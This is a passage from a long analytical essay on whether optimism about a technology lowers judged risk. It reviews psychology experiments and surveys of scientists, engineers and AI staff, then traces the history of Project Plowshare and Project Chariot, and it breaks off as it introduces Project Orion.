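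Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. That is true of most errors with boilers and bicycles, but the argument fails for accidents that kill thousands or contaminate a region for decades, because even one may be too many. His position also involves belief. He wrote that the more we trust future generations to choose wisely, the less we need to anticipate. He also described the idea that each generation should leave the next better off as an article of faith from the days when people still believed in progress.

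Advocates still use Wildavsky's argument. In November 2024, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, cited it against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor had vetoed. AEI (2024) argued that the bill wrongly assumed a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

Wildavsky's theory predicts that people who take risks in order to learn will start with small trials, record what went wrong, and change the design afterwards. Historians can check whether they did. If people in a programme talk about trial and error but keep no record of their errors, they are not taking risks in order to learn.

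### Visions built into designs

Scholars of science and technology have proposed that visions of the future influence engineering even before this, when engineers choose what to build. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for a society's shared ideas of a desirable future that it expects science and technology to bring about. They found that the American state presented itself mainly as a regulator containing a dangerous technology, nuclear power, while South Korea associated nuclear power with national development.

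On this account, a reactor design assumes a certain kind of society, with particular operators, inspectors, factories and electricity grids. Some proposals for new reactors promote automation by arguing that people interfere with the machine, operators by making mistakes and officials by making rules. An engineer who works on such a design has accepted a view of regulators without stating it. Assumptions about society can also determine which hazards engineers calculate, since a team that takes trained and obedient operators for granted will not work out what happens without them.

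Unlike the other theories, this one does not require anyone to hold the belief strongly. A young engineer can inherit the design and its assumptions as ordinary practice. The theory explains why so many hazards seemed to be nobody's decision, but it is hard to refute, because an ingenious interpreter can find a vision behind almost any machine. Practical constraints also shape designs. Manufacturing bottlenecks and experience with military reactors, for example, influenced the Soviet Union's adoption of the RBMK, the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl. To show that a vision mattered, one would want to find two programmes with similar factories and budgets whose designs differed in line with their different visions of the future.

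### Four tests

Since the motives overlap so much, no single document is likely to settle why a programme took a risk. Four observations would each make belief a better explanation than its rivals:

- **The belief is on record before the decision.** A vision that first appears when the programme needs funding, or after an accident, may be a justification that somebody found later.
- **The decision goes against the programme's own evidence.** If engineers had test results showing that the danger exceeded the limit they had set themselves, and the programme went ahead anyway, ignorance cannot be the explanation.
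- **Money or orders do not suffice to explain it.** People may have carried on after the customer lost interest, given up better-paid work, or refused a safety measure that would have cost them almost nothing.
- **A similar programme without the belief behaved differently.** This comes closest to an experiment, and the comparison is only as good as the match in technology, money and deadlines.

A programme can pass some of these tests for reasons other than utopian belief. Promoters of the kind Flyvbjerg describes routinely go against their own evidence to win approval. An enthusiast may have written glowing letters for twenty years and still have signed the launch order only because a general told him to. The evidence that belief led people to accept the risk is strong when old private letters, ignored test results and financial sacrifice all appear in the same programme, and stronger still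 if a less hopeful team with the same machine stopped.

The tests can also miss a real effect. A believer who sees a larger benefit *B* but estimates the risk *p* honestly never contradicts the evidence, so researchers would have to find a document in which he weighs the danger against the promised future. Programmes rarely write that comparison down, and military programmes and private companies can keep their papers secret.

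## Experiments and surveys on optimism and perceived risk

Programmes rarely record how optimism affected their hazard estimates. Psychologists can study the effect by giving people a reason for hope and measuring how their view of the danger changes. They have mostly done this with students and members of the public, who had nothing at stake. Surveys reach the scientists, engineers and company staff who do, but usually show only that the more hopeful among them worry less. Hope may have reduced their worry, but people who worry less may also have chosen these jobs, or they may know something that outsiders don't.

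### Praise for a technology lowers its judged risk

People tend to rate technologies they consider beneficial as low in risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, pointed out that in reality risks and benefits probably rise together, because society would forbid an activity that was both dangerous and useless. They proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from one general feeling about it, good or bad. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychological term for such feelings.

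To test the idea, they had 213 students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. (The group sizes they list add up to 219.) Each student then read a short text on each technology. Depending on the group, the texts described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and did not discuss the other. The low-risk text on nuclear power mentioned the industry's accident record and the federal inspectors stationed at every plant. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of nuclear power's benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits.

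Many students did not respond this way. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent of the time, and moved the opposite way 23 per cent of the time.

The result has nonetheless held up in a much larger sample. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 adults, half of them American and half British, using the same texts. Averaged over the three technologies, the ratings that the texts did not address changed as follows:

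| Argument of the text | Rating the text did not address | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The high-benefit text is the closest these experiments come to techno-utopian belief. On nuclear power, it promised electricity "in an almost unlimited amount", independence from foreign oil and national prosperity, much as enthusiasts did in the 1950s. People who read such texts judged the technologies safer by 0.62 points, a modest shift after reading only a paragraph or two. An engineer who spends a career among enthusiasts hears the same message repeatedly, but the experiment can't show whether the effect accumulates or wears off with repetition.

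The low-benefit text made people rate the technologies as much less useful, as intended, but not as more dangerous. If engineers behave the same way, convincing a team that its grand vision promises less will not make the team more careful. Telling the team about the hazard should work better, and it would also make the vision somewhat less appealing.

These results suggest that hope often raises the expected benefit *B* and lowers the estimated probability *p* at once. Together, the two shifts can lead a team to accept a risk it would reject with either shift alone. Take an accident that would cost 1,000 units and has a true probability of 1 in 50. A team that expects a benefit of 10 units should proceed only if the probability is below about 1 in 101. If hope doubles the expected benefit to 20 units, the ceiling rises to 1 in 51, and the team should still stop. If hope only lowers the estimated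 probability to 1 in 60, a team expecting 10 units should also stop. A team that makes both mistakes will go ahead, because its estimate of 1 in 60 is below the ceiling of 1 in 51.

Efendic and colleagues are cautious about the mechanism, since neither they nor Finucane's team showed directly that feelings cause the link between risk and benefit ratings. People may form a single judgment of whether a technology is good on balance and report it on both scales, or they may take "risky" to mean "bad". If students use the risk scale to express general disapproval, their ratings are not estimates of how often something will break, and we can infer little from them about an engineering analyst who multiplies failure rates. If the feeling comes first and shapes the estimate, the analyst is vulnerable too, especially when deciding which failures to include.

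In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Excluding cigarettes and solar power, which drew extreme scores, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a more lenient one-tailed test. If it is real, time pressure makes people rely more on their general feeling about a project, so a deadline can strengthen the effect of belief on a bad estimate as well as being a rival explanation for it. But the sample was small, and a five-second limit is a poor model of a launch date six months away.

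### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated both clearly higher than the manager whose mission had failed, so luck affected their ratings.

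In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their numerical estimate of the probability of failure. A team can therefore keep calculating risk honestly while making riskier decisions, and a historian who looked only at the official figures would miss the change.

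A near miss is often evidence that a design is flawed. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a valve has a design flaw, and that a flawed valve would stick briefly on one run in five and a sound one on one run in a hundred. If the valve sticks once and nobody is hurt, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 69 per cent. If they record the run only as "no accident", their estimate will stay at about 10 per cent, because most runs end without an accident whether or not the valve is flawed.

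Expertise in risk does not seem to protect people from this mistake. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports a study in which members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose how much insurance to buy. In both groups, those who had experienced a near miss bought less than those who had not, and some bought none. People who had escaped a disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane.

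The effect of a near miss seems to depend on how people interpret it. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

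The near-miss effect looks like a small laboratory version of normalization of deviance, and it supports the view that ordinary experience can make a programme careless even without utopian belief. Belief could still influence how people interpret a near miss, because someone who is sure that a design is sound will more easily take one as proof that the design is tough. That is plausible, but it is an inference from two separate lines of research.

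### The same information and different worldviews

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues looked at a broader kind of prior belief, people's preferences about how society should be organised. In December 2006 they surveyed 1,862 American adults about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which most of the participants knew little about. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, describe how they scored each person on two scales. One ran from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. About 1,500 participants read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks. Everyone then judged, on a four-point scale, whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Higher scores are more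 favourable:

| Participants | Definition only | Benefits and risks described |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The balanced text did not change the average view, but it made people who favour markets and established authority more optimistic and people who favour equality and solidarity more worried, by the same amount. Kahan's team explains this by what each group stands to lose if the risks are real. Individualists like private enterprise, and admitting that a product is dangerous would justify restraining business. Egalitarians and communitarians already see commerce as a source of inequality or selfishness, so they find the same warning easier to believe.

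The shifts are small, about a sixth of a point, and the researchers used lenient one-tailed tests. Splitting 350 informed participants four ways also leaves few people in each group. Kahan's theory is still useful because it explains how engineers who already dislike regulation can discount a hazard that would justify a regulator, whereas one might expect them to underestimate the hazard first and then see no need for a regulator. Howard Scott's followers, who thought that legislators never accomplished anything, would be good candidates for this kind of reasoning.

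The same survey tested the idea that people who know more about a technology worry less because of what they know. Among participants who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47 per cent of the rest. Earlier pollsters had concluded that support would grow as people learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the published version, calls this the familiarity hypothesis and rejects it.

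Two findings suggest that familiarity with nanotechnology does not in itself make people more favourable to it. People who were new to the subject did not become more favourable on average when they read about it. And people who were already familiar with it were also less worried about unrelated things, including nuclear power, pornography, private gun ownership, gay marriage and mad cow disease, which learning about nanotechnology could not explain. Something else must make some people both curious about new technology and relaxed about danger. Their backgrounds and values may be the explanation, since white people, men, the highly educated and individualists were the most likely to have heard of nanotechnology. The team's model gave a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist views a 63 per cent chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10 per cent for an African American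 who was average in every other respect.

That is a strong argument about newspaper readers but a weaker one about engineers, whose training involves far more than reading two paragraphs. The experiment refutes the idea that a little information makes people optimistic, but someone who works on a technology for years could still learn that most fears about it are groundless.

### Scientists by field, employer and politics

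Surveys of scientists test this more directly, because all the respondents are well informed. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, compared the views of several American leadership groups, including scientists and journalists. They argued that fear of nuclear power was partly a stand-in for wider criticism of American society, and that journalists' politics influenced news coverage, which misled the public about what scientists thought. In their account, the experts were calm because they were informed, and ideology had distorted the judgement of those who were worried.

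Rothman and Lichter applied this reasoning to critics of nuclear power, but it applies equally to supporters. If distrust of big business can raise someone's estimate of a reactor's danger, faith in progress can lower it. A correlation between politics and perceived risk doesn't show which side's estimate is correct.

For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw larger nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

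The difference between fields is partly a difference in knowledge. Physicists know more about how a container holds its contents, biologists know more about what happens to living tissue if it doesn't, and each may be calmer about the part they understand. Knowledge is a weaker explanation for the difference between employers, since two physicists with the same training ought to agree about nuclear waste wherever they work. Their disagreement could come from money, from their colleagues' opinions, or from physicists who worry about waste turning down jobs that involve producing it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

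The sociologist Erin Cech avoided part of that difficulty by following the same people over time. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) reports her repeated surveys of more than 300 engineering students during their degrees at four American colleges, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students rated how important they found professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare fell significantly between entry and graduation. Because the same students answered each time, the kind of person who enrols in engineering cannot explain the fall. Growing older might explain it, since students of any subject can lose some idealism by their final year. But Cech also found that students' concern was related to how much their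 own programme emphasised public welfare, which suggests that the teaching had some influence.

Cech's result fits techno-utopian ideology rather badly, because the students came to see technology's social consequences as less important to their work but did not come to expect more from technology. Cech attributes the change to a professional culture that keeps politics out of engineering and ranks technical skill above social understanding. An engineer trained in that way might overlook a danger to the public because it seems to be someone else's responsibility. In the historical record, that engineer could look much like one who overlooked the same danger because they believed the technology's benefits were too great to delay, and one would need private papers to tell them apart.

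### AI company staff and the public

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, has compared its own staff with the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups about the future of AI. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees, polled in August 2026 with mostly identical questions. The two groups roughly agreed about what AI could already do, but they expected very different things from the next four years:

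| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US adults: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US adults: those with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 (US adults: workers) | 5% | over half |
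| Median economic growth in 2030, calculated from each person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Few economies have ever grown by 17 per cent in a year, and a country that kept growing at that rate would soon be unrecognisable. The survey is an unusually clear measure of expected benefit, because it shows that the staff expect society to be transformed soon.

Staff don't play down the harms of AI, at least on unemployment, although we would expect them to if general enthusiasm influenced them as it did Finucane's students. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public have similar ideas about how automation affects jobs but differ over how capable AI will become.

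Unemployment is a different kind of harm, though, because it would result from the technology working well. The affect heuristic concerns the fear that something will go badly wrong, and a person can expect mass layoffs and still be careless about accidents. Some employees may also have answered as they thought a good employee should, because their own company ran the survey and published the result.

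Surveys of the public and of AI users also find hope and worry in the same people. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, while 64 per cent feared that it would cost people their jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that the Claude users who had gained the most speed from AI worried more about losing jobs to it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users in 159 countries, includes a lawyer in Israel who used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read unaided. These users chose the product and chose to answer its maker's questions, so they do not represent everyone, but they should show the effect if liking a technology always made it look safe.

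One reason for the difference may be that hopes and fears about AI both rest on the belief that it will become very powerful. Someone who believes this has grounds to expect both larger benefits and larger dangers, whereas a student rating food preservatives mostly decides whether they are good or bad. A techno-utopian community can include people who believe the technology is powerful and people who believe it is good, but only the latter have an obvious reason to lower their estimate of harm.

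### AI researchers who expect good and fear the worst

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers' hopes and fears. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals responded. Some 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent of all respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 70 per cent thought the field should give safety research a higher priority than it did.

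Multiplying the two shares shows that about a third of all respondents were optimists who took a catastrophe seriously. Under the rule from the last section, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent should go ahead only if the expected benefit is at least a nineteenth of the loss. It is hard to say what benefit would meet that threshold when the loss is human extinction. Still, given these figures, underestimating the risk is unlikely to be why these people stay in the field. Either they accept a risk that they have put a number on, or they think their own work doesn't add to it, which may well be true of someone who studies image compression. Surveys like this are also limited because many researchers don't reply, and those with strong views may be more willing to do so.

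Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 1,000 American AI experts with more than 5,000 adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. But the two groups had similar views on regulation, with 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worrying more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. This counts against the prediction that hopeful people see regulators as an obstacle to human welfare, at least for experts in general. It is weaker evidence about the executives who decide how their companies respond to a particular bill, so their stated beliefs and conduct have to be examined separately.

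*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present-day harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, as they might have if people had only a fixed amount of worry. Like the participants in Finucane's experiment, these were members of the public reading a few lines of text.

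### Do enthusiasts simply know more?

The strongest defence of insiders who see little risk is that they are right. Anthropic's staff use AI more intensively than most people, so their forecasts may be better than the public's, and we will know by 2030 whether they are. Nuclear engineers may have feared reactors less than biologists did because the engineers understood the safeguards. A critic who attributes every low estimate to ideology assumes that the true risk is high, which is the point in dispute.

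Knowledge explains part of the difference, but the studies give reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that employer mattered as well as field. The risk specialists who had escaped a disaster by luck made the same mistake about insurance as the public. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found over several studies that people who understood AI less were usually more willing to use it. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it did. This shows that enthusiasm for AI can come from not understanding it, but it is only indirect evidence about risk, because people can be willing to use a product without judging it safe.

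Self-selection is harder to rule out than ignorance. A company that hires people who believe in its mission will have a hopeful staff even if working there changes nobody's mind. To separate self-selection from the effect of working there, researchers would have to question recruits before their first day and again each year, as Cech did with students, and keep questioning those who leave. Dissenters often leave, so a survey of current staff can show growing confidence even if nobody has become more confident.

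An experiment could test whether optimism about a technology changes engineers' estimates of its risk. Researchers would give practising engineers the same test data on a real component, have half of them read an account of the splendid future it will help to build, and ask everyone to estimate its probability of failure. A difference between the two groups would show how much hope changes professional estimates. Researchers could also give half of each group a deadline to see whether pressure makes the effect larger, and compare the estimates with the component's actual failures to see which group was more accurate.

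## Nuclear explosives for peaceful ends: Project Plowshare and Project Orion

Between 1961 and 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set off 35 nuclear explosives in 27 tests to see whether they could do civilian work, such as digging harbours and freeing natural gas from rock. It called the programme Project Plowshare, after the verse in Isaiah about beating swords into plowshares. The physicists who ran Plowshare had careers and contracts at stake, unlike the students in experiments on hope and risk, and historians can now read many of their forecasts and letters. Dan O'Neill, an oral historian in Alaska, spent seven years on this material and found thirty-year-old correspondence in files at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that led the programme. David Norton's review of O'Neill's *The Firecracker Boys* (1994) gives a good account of his findings.

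### Plans to reshape the earth

Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives*, traces the idea to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist, wondered whether nuclear explosives could dig a new canal. The next year Livermore fired a 1.7-kiloton device deep inside a Nevada mountain, and it left a cavity much as the physicists had predicted. Oil, gas and mining companies took an interest. By the end of 1958 Livermore's director, Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, had a long list of projects. According to *Bombs for Peace* (NNSS, 2023), a history sheet from the Nevada test site, the list included a channel through a Pacific reef, two harbours and a canal in Alaska, oil from tar sands, and artificial aquifers.

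Teller's public statements sound like techno-utopian belief. "We will change the earth's surface to suit us," he wrote in a 1962 book. On a visit to Alaska in June 1959 he told a newspaper, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card." He was there to promote a project, so that remark could be salesmanship.

According to Joaqlin Estus of ICT, a Native American news outlet, the Alaskan economist George Rogers told Teller that people near a proposed harbour lived on sea mammals and caribou. Teller replied that they would have to change their way of life, and that once the Arctic had coal mines "they can become coal miners". The coal lay hundreds of miles away, and ice closed the sea at the site for nine months of the year, so Teller proposed building a railway and warehouses. He answered each objection by adding something else that did not exist yet, without lowering the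 benefit he expected.

### Project Chariot

Project Chariot was the AEC's plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson, on Alaska's north-west coast. The AEC chose the site largely from library research, and in June 1958 it applied for 1,600 square miles of land around it. The original plan was to bury six devices with a total yield of 2.4 megatons, about 160 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Promoters called the site "a barren wasteland" far from any human habitation, but the Inupiat village of Point Hope was 32 miles (51 km) away and Kivalina was 41 miles away, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site*.

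The AEC did not hold a public meeting in Point Hope until March 1960, almost two years after it applied for the land. By then the residents knew what fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had done to people downwind. They set up a village council and wrote letters questioning the AEC's right to use their hunting grounds. "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted," Kitty Kinneeveauk told the officials. In November 1961 representatives of a dozen Inupiat and Yup'ik villages met at Barrow to plan how to stop the project. That meeting led to a newspaper, the *Tundra Times*, and helped start the campaign that won Alaska Natives a land settlement from Congress in 1971.

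By January 1959 the AEC had dropped the harbour as a goal, redefined Chariot as an experiment in making craters and cut the yield to 460 kilotons. In 1960 it cut the yield again, to 280 kilotons. The Alaska Conservation Society described these changes in a March 1961 bulletin, which the Sierra Club's *Project Chariot* reprinted that May. The society opposed the project, but its account drew on three scientists who had worked on Chariot's environmental studies: the botanist Leslie Viereck, the mammal specialist William Pruitt and the geographer Don Foote. According to the bulletin, one strong storm could carry 27,000 cubic yards of beach material a day past the harbour mouth.

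The bulletin also explained why the AEC's fallout forecast was uncertain. The share of radioactivity that escapes from a buried explosion depends mainly on the explosion's "comparative depth", which is the actual depth in feet divided by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A 1955 test at a comparative depth of 63 feet released 90 to 99 per cent of its radioactivity. A much smaller test in 1958, at 210 feet, released 1 or 2 per cent. Chariot's devices would be buried at a comparative depth of about 160 feet, or roughly 940 feet underground for the largest, at 200 kilotons. Nobody had fired a nuclear device at that comparative depth or in frozen mudstone, or fired a row of them at once.

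The AEC expected about 15 per cent of the radioactivity to escape. A straight line between the two earlier tests gives about 33 per cent, and a line on a logarithmic scale gives about 6 per cent, so the tests could not establish whether the forecast was too high or too low. In July 1962 a Plowshare cratering test called Sedan, with little more than a third of Chariot's yield, produced five times the fallout the AEC had forecast.

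### The biologists and their employers

Biologists at the University of Alaska had complained that the plans for Chariot included no ecological assessment. In 1959 the AEC gave the university a $107,000 contract to study the environment around the site, and John Wolfe, an ecologist on the AEC's staff, chaired a committee to oversee the work. The same year the university awarded Teller an honorary doctorate.

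Viereck came to believe that the committee had reached its conclusions before the biologists had their results. In June 1959 AEC and Livermore physicists had named March and April as the best months for the blast. In January 1960 the committee recommended the same months, partly on the ground that snow would cover most of the plants. No one had yet studied the valley in March or April, and when the biologists did so that spring, they found 29 per cent of it bare of snow. March and April were also among the most important months for Point Hope's hunters. Wolfe had Foote's report that losing the harvest in any month could bring "profound hardship" to the village, but in August 1960 he told reporters that there were "no biological objections" to the blast.

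Viereck, Pruitt and two colleagues protested in writing that June, and Wolfe promised a new statement, but they never received it. In December Viereck told the university's president and the committee that he would leave the project when his contract ended. He wrote that a scientist's first duty was to truth and personal integrity, and only then to a university, company or government. When one of Alaska's senators asked the AEC whether some of its researchers disagreed with its conclusions, the general manager avoided a direct answer and replied that Foote was the only investigator to develop "this extreme attitude".

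The university did not keep Viereck on its staff. In 1962 it fired Pruitt, who had resisted changes to his report to the AEC and criticised the project in public. The University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes* acknowledges both episodes. In 1993 the university gave the two men honorary doctorates after faculty members campaigned for it.

These dissenters lost their posts because of the university, a contractor, and not because of the believers at Livermore. In Norton's reading, the university's president, William Wood, cared passionately about his young institution and expected staff on contract research to be loyal to the client. Wood could have acted as he did without believing that bombs would remake the Arctic, since a university that depends on federal money has a reason to get rid of a troublesome botanist. The general manager's reply is closer to what one would expect from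 believers, because he described the objector's attitude and did not address the objection.

The AEC can fairly say in its defence that it paid for the research that counted most against Chariot. Wolfe let the university's scientists publish without his committee's approval. Viereck, in the letter that ended his part in the project, called the study one of the best ever done in an Arctic region. In 1966 the AEC published 42 of the studies in a volume of about 1,200 pages. They traced radioactivity from lichens to the caribou that eat them and then to the people who eat the caribou. Before these findings, a spokesman for the committee had reassured hunters that a caribou standing just outside a 20-mile radius would receive no more radiation from the blast than it normally receives in a year. That may have been true of direct exposure, but it left out the radioactivity in what the animal ate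 afterwards.

However, the biologists had to ask for the ecological work, and the committee announced its conclusions early. According to Norton, Wolfe also withheld the results of the second field season while publishing the committee's opinions. O'Neill does not claim to know why. I think the AEC deserves credit for funding honest science but not for how it reported that science to Alaskans.

Alaska's House of Representatives then passed a resolution calling for a halt until the AEC could give scientific assurances of safety, and the state Senate added a request that independent scientists judge the data. The governor said there would be no explosion until the state was satisfied. The AEC dropped Chariot in August 1962. The Department of Energy, which inherited the site, attributes the decision to strong public opposition and to information from other Plowshare work.

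That month government scientists spread soil from a Nevada nuclear test on plots at the site to see how water would move the radioactivity, then buried the soil there. O'Neill found the records thirty years later. According to risk assessments, the material had never endangered anyone, but the people of Point Hope were angry and afraid, and the government dug it up in 1993.

### What the tests did

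Plowshare's first explosion, Gnome, took place in New Mexico in December 1961 before several hundred people, including guests from 13 nations. Its designers meant the 3-kiloton blast to stay underground, but within minutes a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft, and officials had to close the exit road and wash down cars. The table compares forecasts and results for six of the tests.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
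|---|---|---|
| Gnome, 1961 | No release of radioactivity | Radioactive cloud from the shaft |
| Sedan, 1962 | Limited fallout | Five times the forecast fallout |
| Palanquin, 1965 | Lower radiation and no crater | A crater, debris about 2,500 metres above it, and a cloud that nearly reached Canada |
| Gasbuggy, 1967 | Seven times as much recoverable gas as conventional methods, with some tritium | Radioactivity contained, but gas with significant tritium that the company could not sell |
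| Rulison, 1969 | More gas from a Colorado field | Nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month, but the AEC barred its sale because of tritium |
| Rio Blanco, 1973 | Three blasts forming one tall chimney of broken rock | Separate cavities, no gas in the top one, and radioactive strontium in what the well produced |

Gnome, Sedan and Palanquin all released more radioactivity than forecasters expected. If forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction, three errors will all fall on the same side one time in four. The three tests are therefore only weak evidence of bias, especially since historians are more likely to write about tests that went wrong. Still, they fit the idea that people who are hopeful about a design leave out some of the ways it can fail.

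Gasbuggy was a different kind of failure. The El Paso Natural Gas Company wanted a 29-kiloton explosion to fracture tight rock under New Mexico. Before the shot, a Livermore representative correctly told a public meeting that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would make the gas unfit for unrestricted use unless El Paso diluted it with clean gas. But Livermore and its partners were wrong about whether anyone could sell the gas, and they repeated the mistake twice.

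Companies had a financial reason to take part, since a 1967 study suggested that nuclear explosives could add at least 18 years to the national gas supply at low cost. The Austral Oil Company, which sponsored the Rulison test, spent nearly double its contract estimate and earned nothing. The gas experiments cost more than $80 million in all. The AEC had a mandate both to promote and to regulate atomic energy, but it did refuse to let Austral sell contaminated gas.

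### Treaties, environmental law and neighbours

International agreements held Plowshare back from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, months after the AEC announced the programme, and resumed in 1961. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited any nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set it off. Digging a canal with nuclear explosives throws radioactive earth into the air, so the treaty threatened the most ambitious part of the programme.

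The AEC responded by reading the treaty narrowly, holding that a country broke it only if instruments abroad measured radioactivity above internationally accepted standards. This let it keep planning a sea-level canal across Central America, and in 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million to study one. The researchers' fallout maps suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. In 1970 the study commission advised the government not to base any canal decision on nuclear excavation becoming available.

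The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, made the remaining plans public by requiring federal agencies to publish an assessment of the environmental effects of major projects and to invite comments. Norton describes the Chariot volume as the working prototype for these assessments. The Rio Blanco assessment estimated the largest dose to local people at under 1 per cent of annual background radiation, but it drew much criticism. The AEC had met less formal resistance at Rulison, where Austral's lease meant that it needed no state approval. Conservation groups sued, which delayed the Rulison shot but did not stop it.

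Residents stopped a project in Pennsylvania without any new law. In Project Ketch, the AEC and the Columbia Gas Corporation wanted to create an underground gas store with a 24-kiloton explosion. The AEC called the site a "hole in the map", although it was about 48 km from Pennsylvania State University's town. Residents gathered 4,600 signatures, and at a public forum in April 1968 they questioned the project's supporters for more than three and a half hours. An engineering professor who attended noted that their objections seemed to rest on "fear of the unknown". Residents also had a practical argument, since the store would employ two to four people, according to one local headline. Columbia Gas withdrew its application within three months.

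Outside checks stopped projects that Plowshare's own staff would probably have carried out. Pell writes that the programme's supporters hardly lost faith despite all its failures, and the government did not end it until 1977.

### Project Orion and the price of a launch

Physicists on Project Orion had a similar vision and discussed the harm it could do to people much more frankly. They wanted to build a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, had proposed the principle in the 1940s, and the bomb designer Theodore Taylor turned it into a project at the company General Atomic in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The ship would drop a small bomb behind it, and the hot debris from the explosion would strike a heavy plate joined to the ship by shock absorbers. In one design, 200 bombs would lift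 the ship to 125,000 feet and 600 more would put it into orbit, according to *The Grandest Rocket Ever*, published in Discover by George Dyson, the son of one of the project's leading physicists.

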